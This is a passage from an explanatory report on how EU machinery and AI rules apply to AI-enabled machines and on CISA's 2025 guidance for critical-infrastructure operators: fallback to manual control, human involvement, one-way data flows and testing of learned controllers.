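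The Digital Omnibus also changes which law applies to machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a 2026 article by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, explains that the technical requirements for high-risk AI will move into the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, only a few provisions of the AI Act continue to apply to these machines.

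The European Commission still has to adopt the new machinery requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028, more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. During that gap, the regulation's general health and safety requirements apply to AI as they do to everything else in a machine. Once harmonised standards written for the AI Act are available, manufacturers may also use them to show that they meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI.

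Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because AI increasingly does what mechanical guards or human judgement once did, and its failure can injure or kill workers. The regulation does require the Commission to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP thinks that the change is meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The criticism is therefore strongest for the period before the new requirements apply.

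### Government guidance for plant operators

The EU rules mainly concern those who make and sell machines and AI systems, while the 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners advises operators of critical infrastructure. Much of this guidance matches the designs in the table. It recommends setting thresholds at which a plant returns from AI to a non-AI system, for example when the AI system performs too poorly. It also recommends that each AI-enabled process be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and that operators update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways the AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

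The agencies advise limiting direct control by AI unless a person is involved in the decision, since problems can grow before operators notice them. The control-room experiment shows the difficulty with this advice, because some people took several minutes to take over and those with AI advice understood the plant less well. The agencies themselves warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand.

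To reduce the risk of attack, they prefer systems in which the plant sends data out but the AI system has no permanent access back in. This suits a program that recommends settings to an operator, but it would rule out some existing arrangements or at least make them harder to justify. Google's data-centre controller, for example, runs on remote computers and communicates constantly with the cooling equipment, so it needs a route back into the plant. A controller installed on site would avoid this, though its updates would still need a secure route.

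The agencies also recommend regularly refining AI models with new data, which can correct drift but makes earlier test results less relevant. A plant can reduce this problem by updating the learned controller while leaving a simple, separately tested supervisor unchanged. If the supervisor is also learned, each update to it requires new tests for missed detections and false alarms. CISA advises running such tests in simulation or on non-production equipment before the new version controls a working plant. It also warns that AI systems may still not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.
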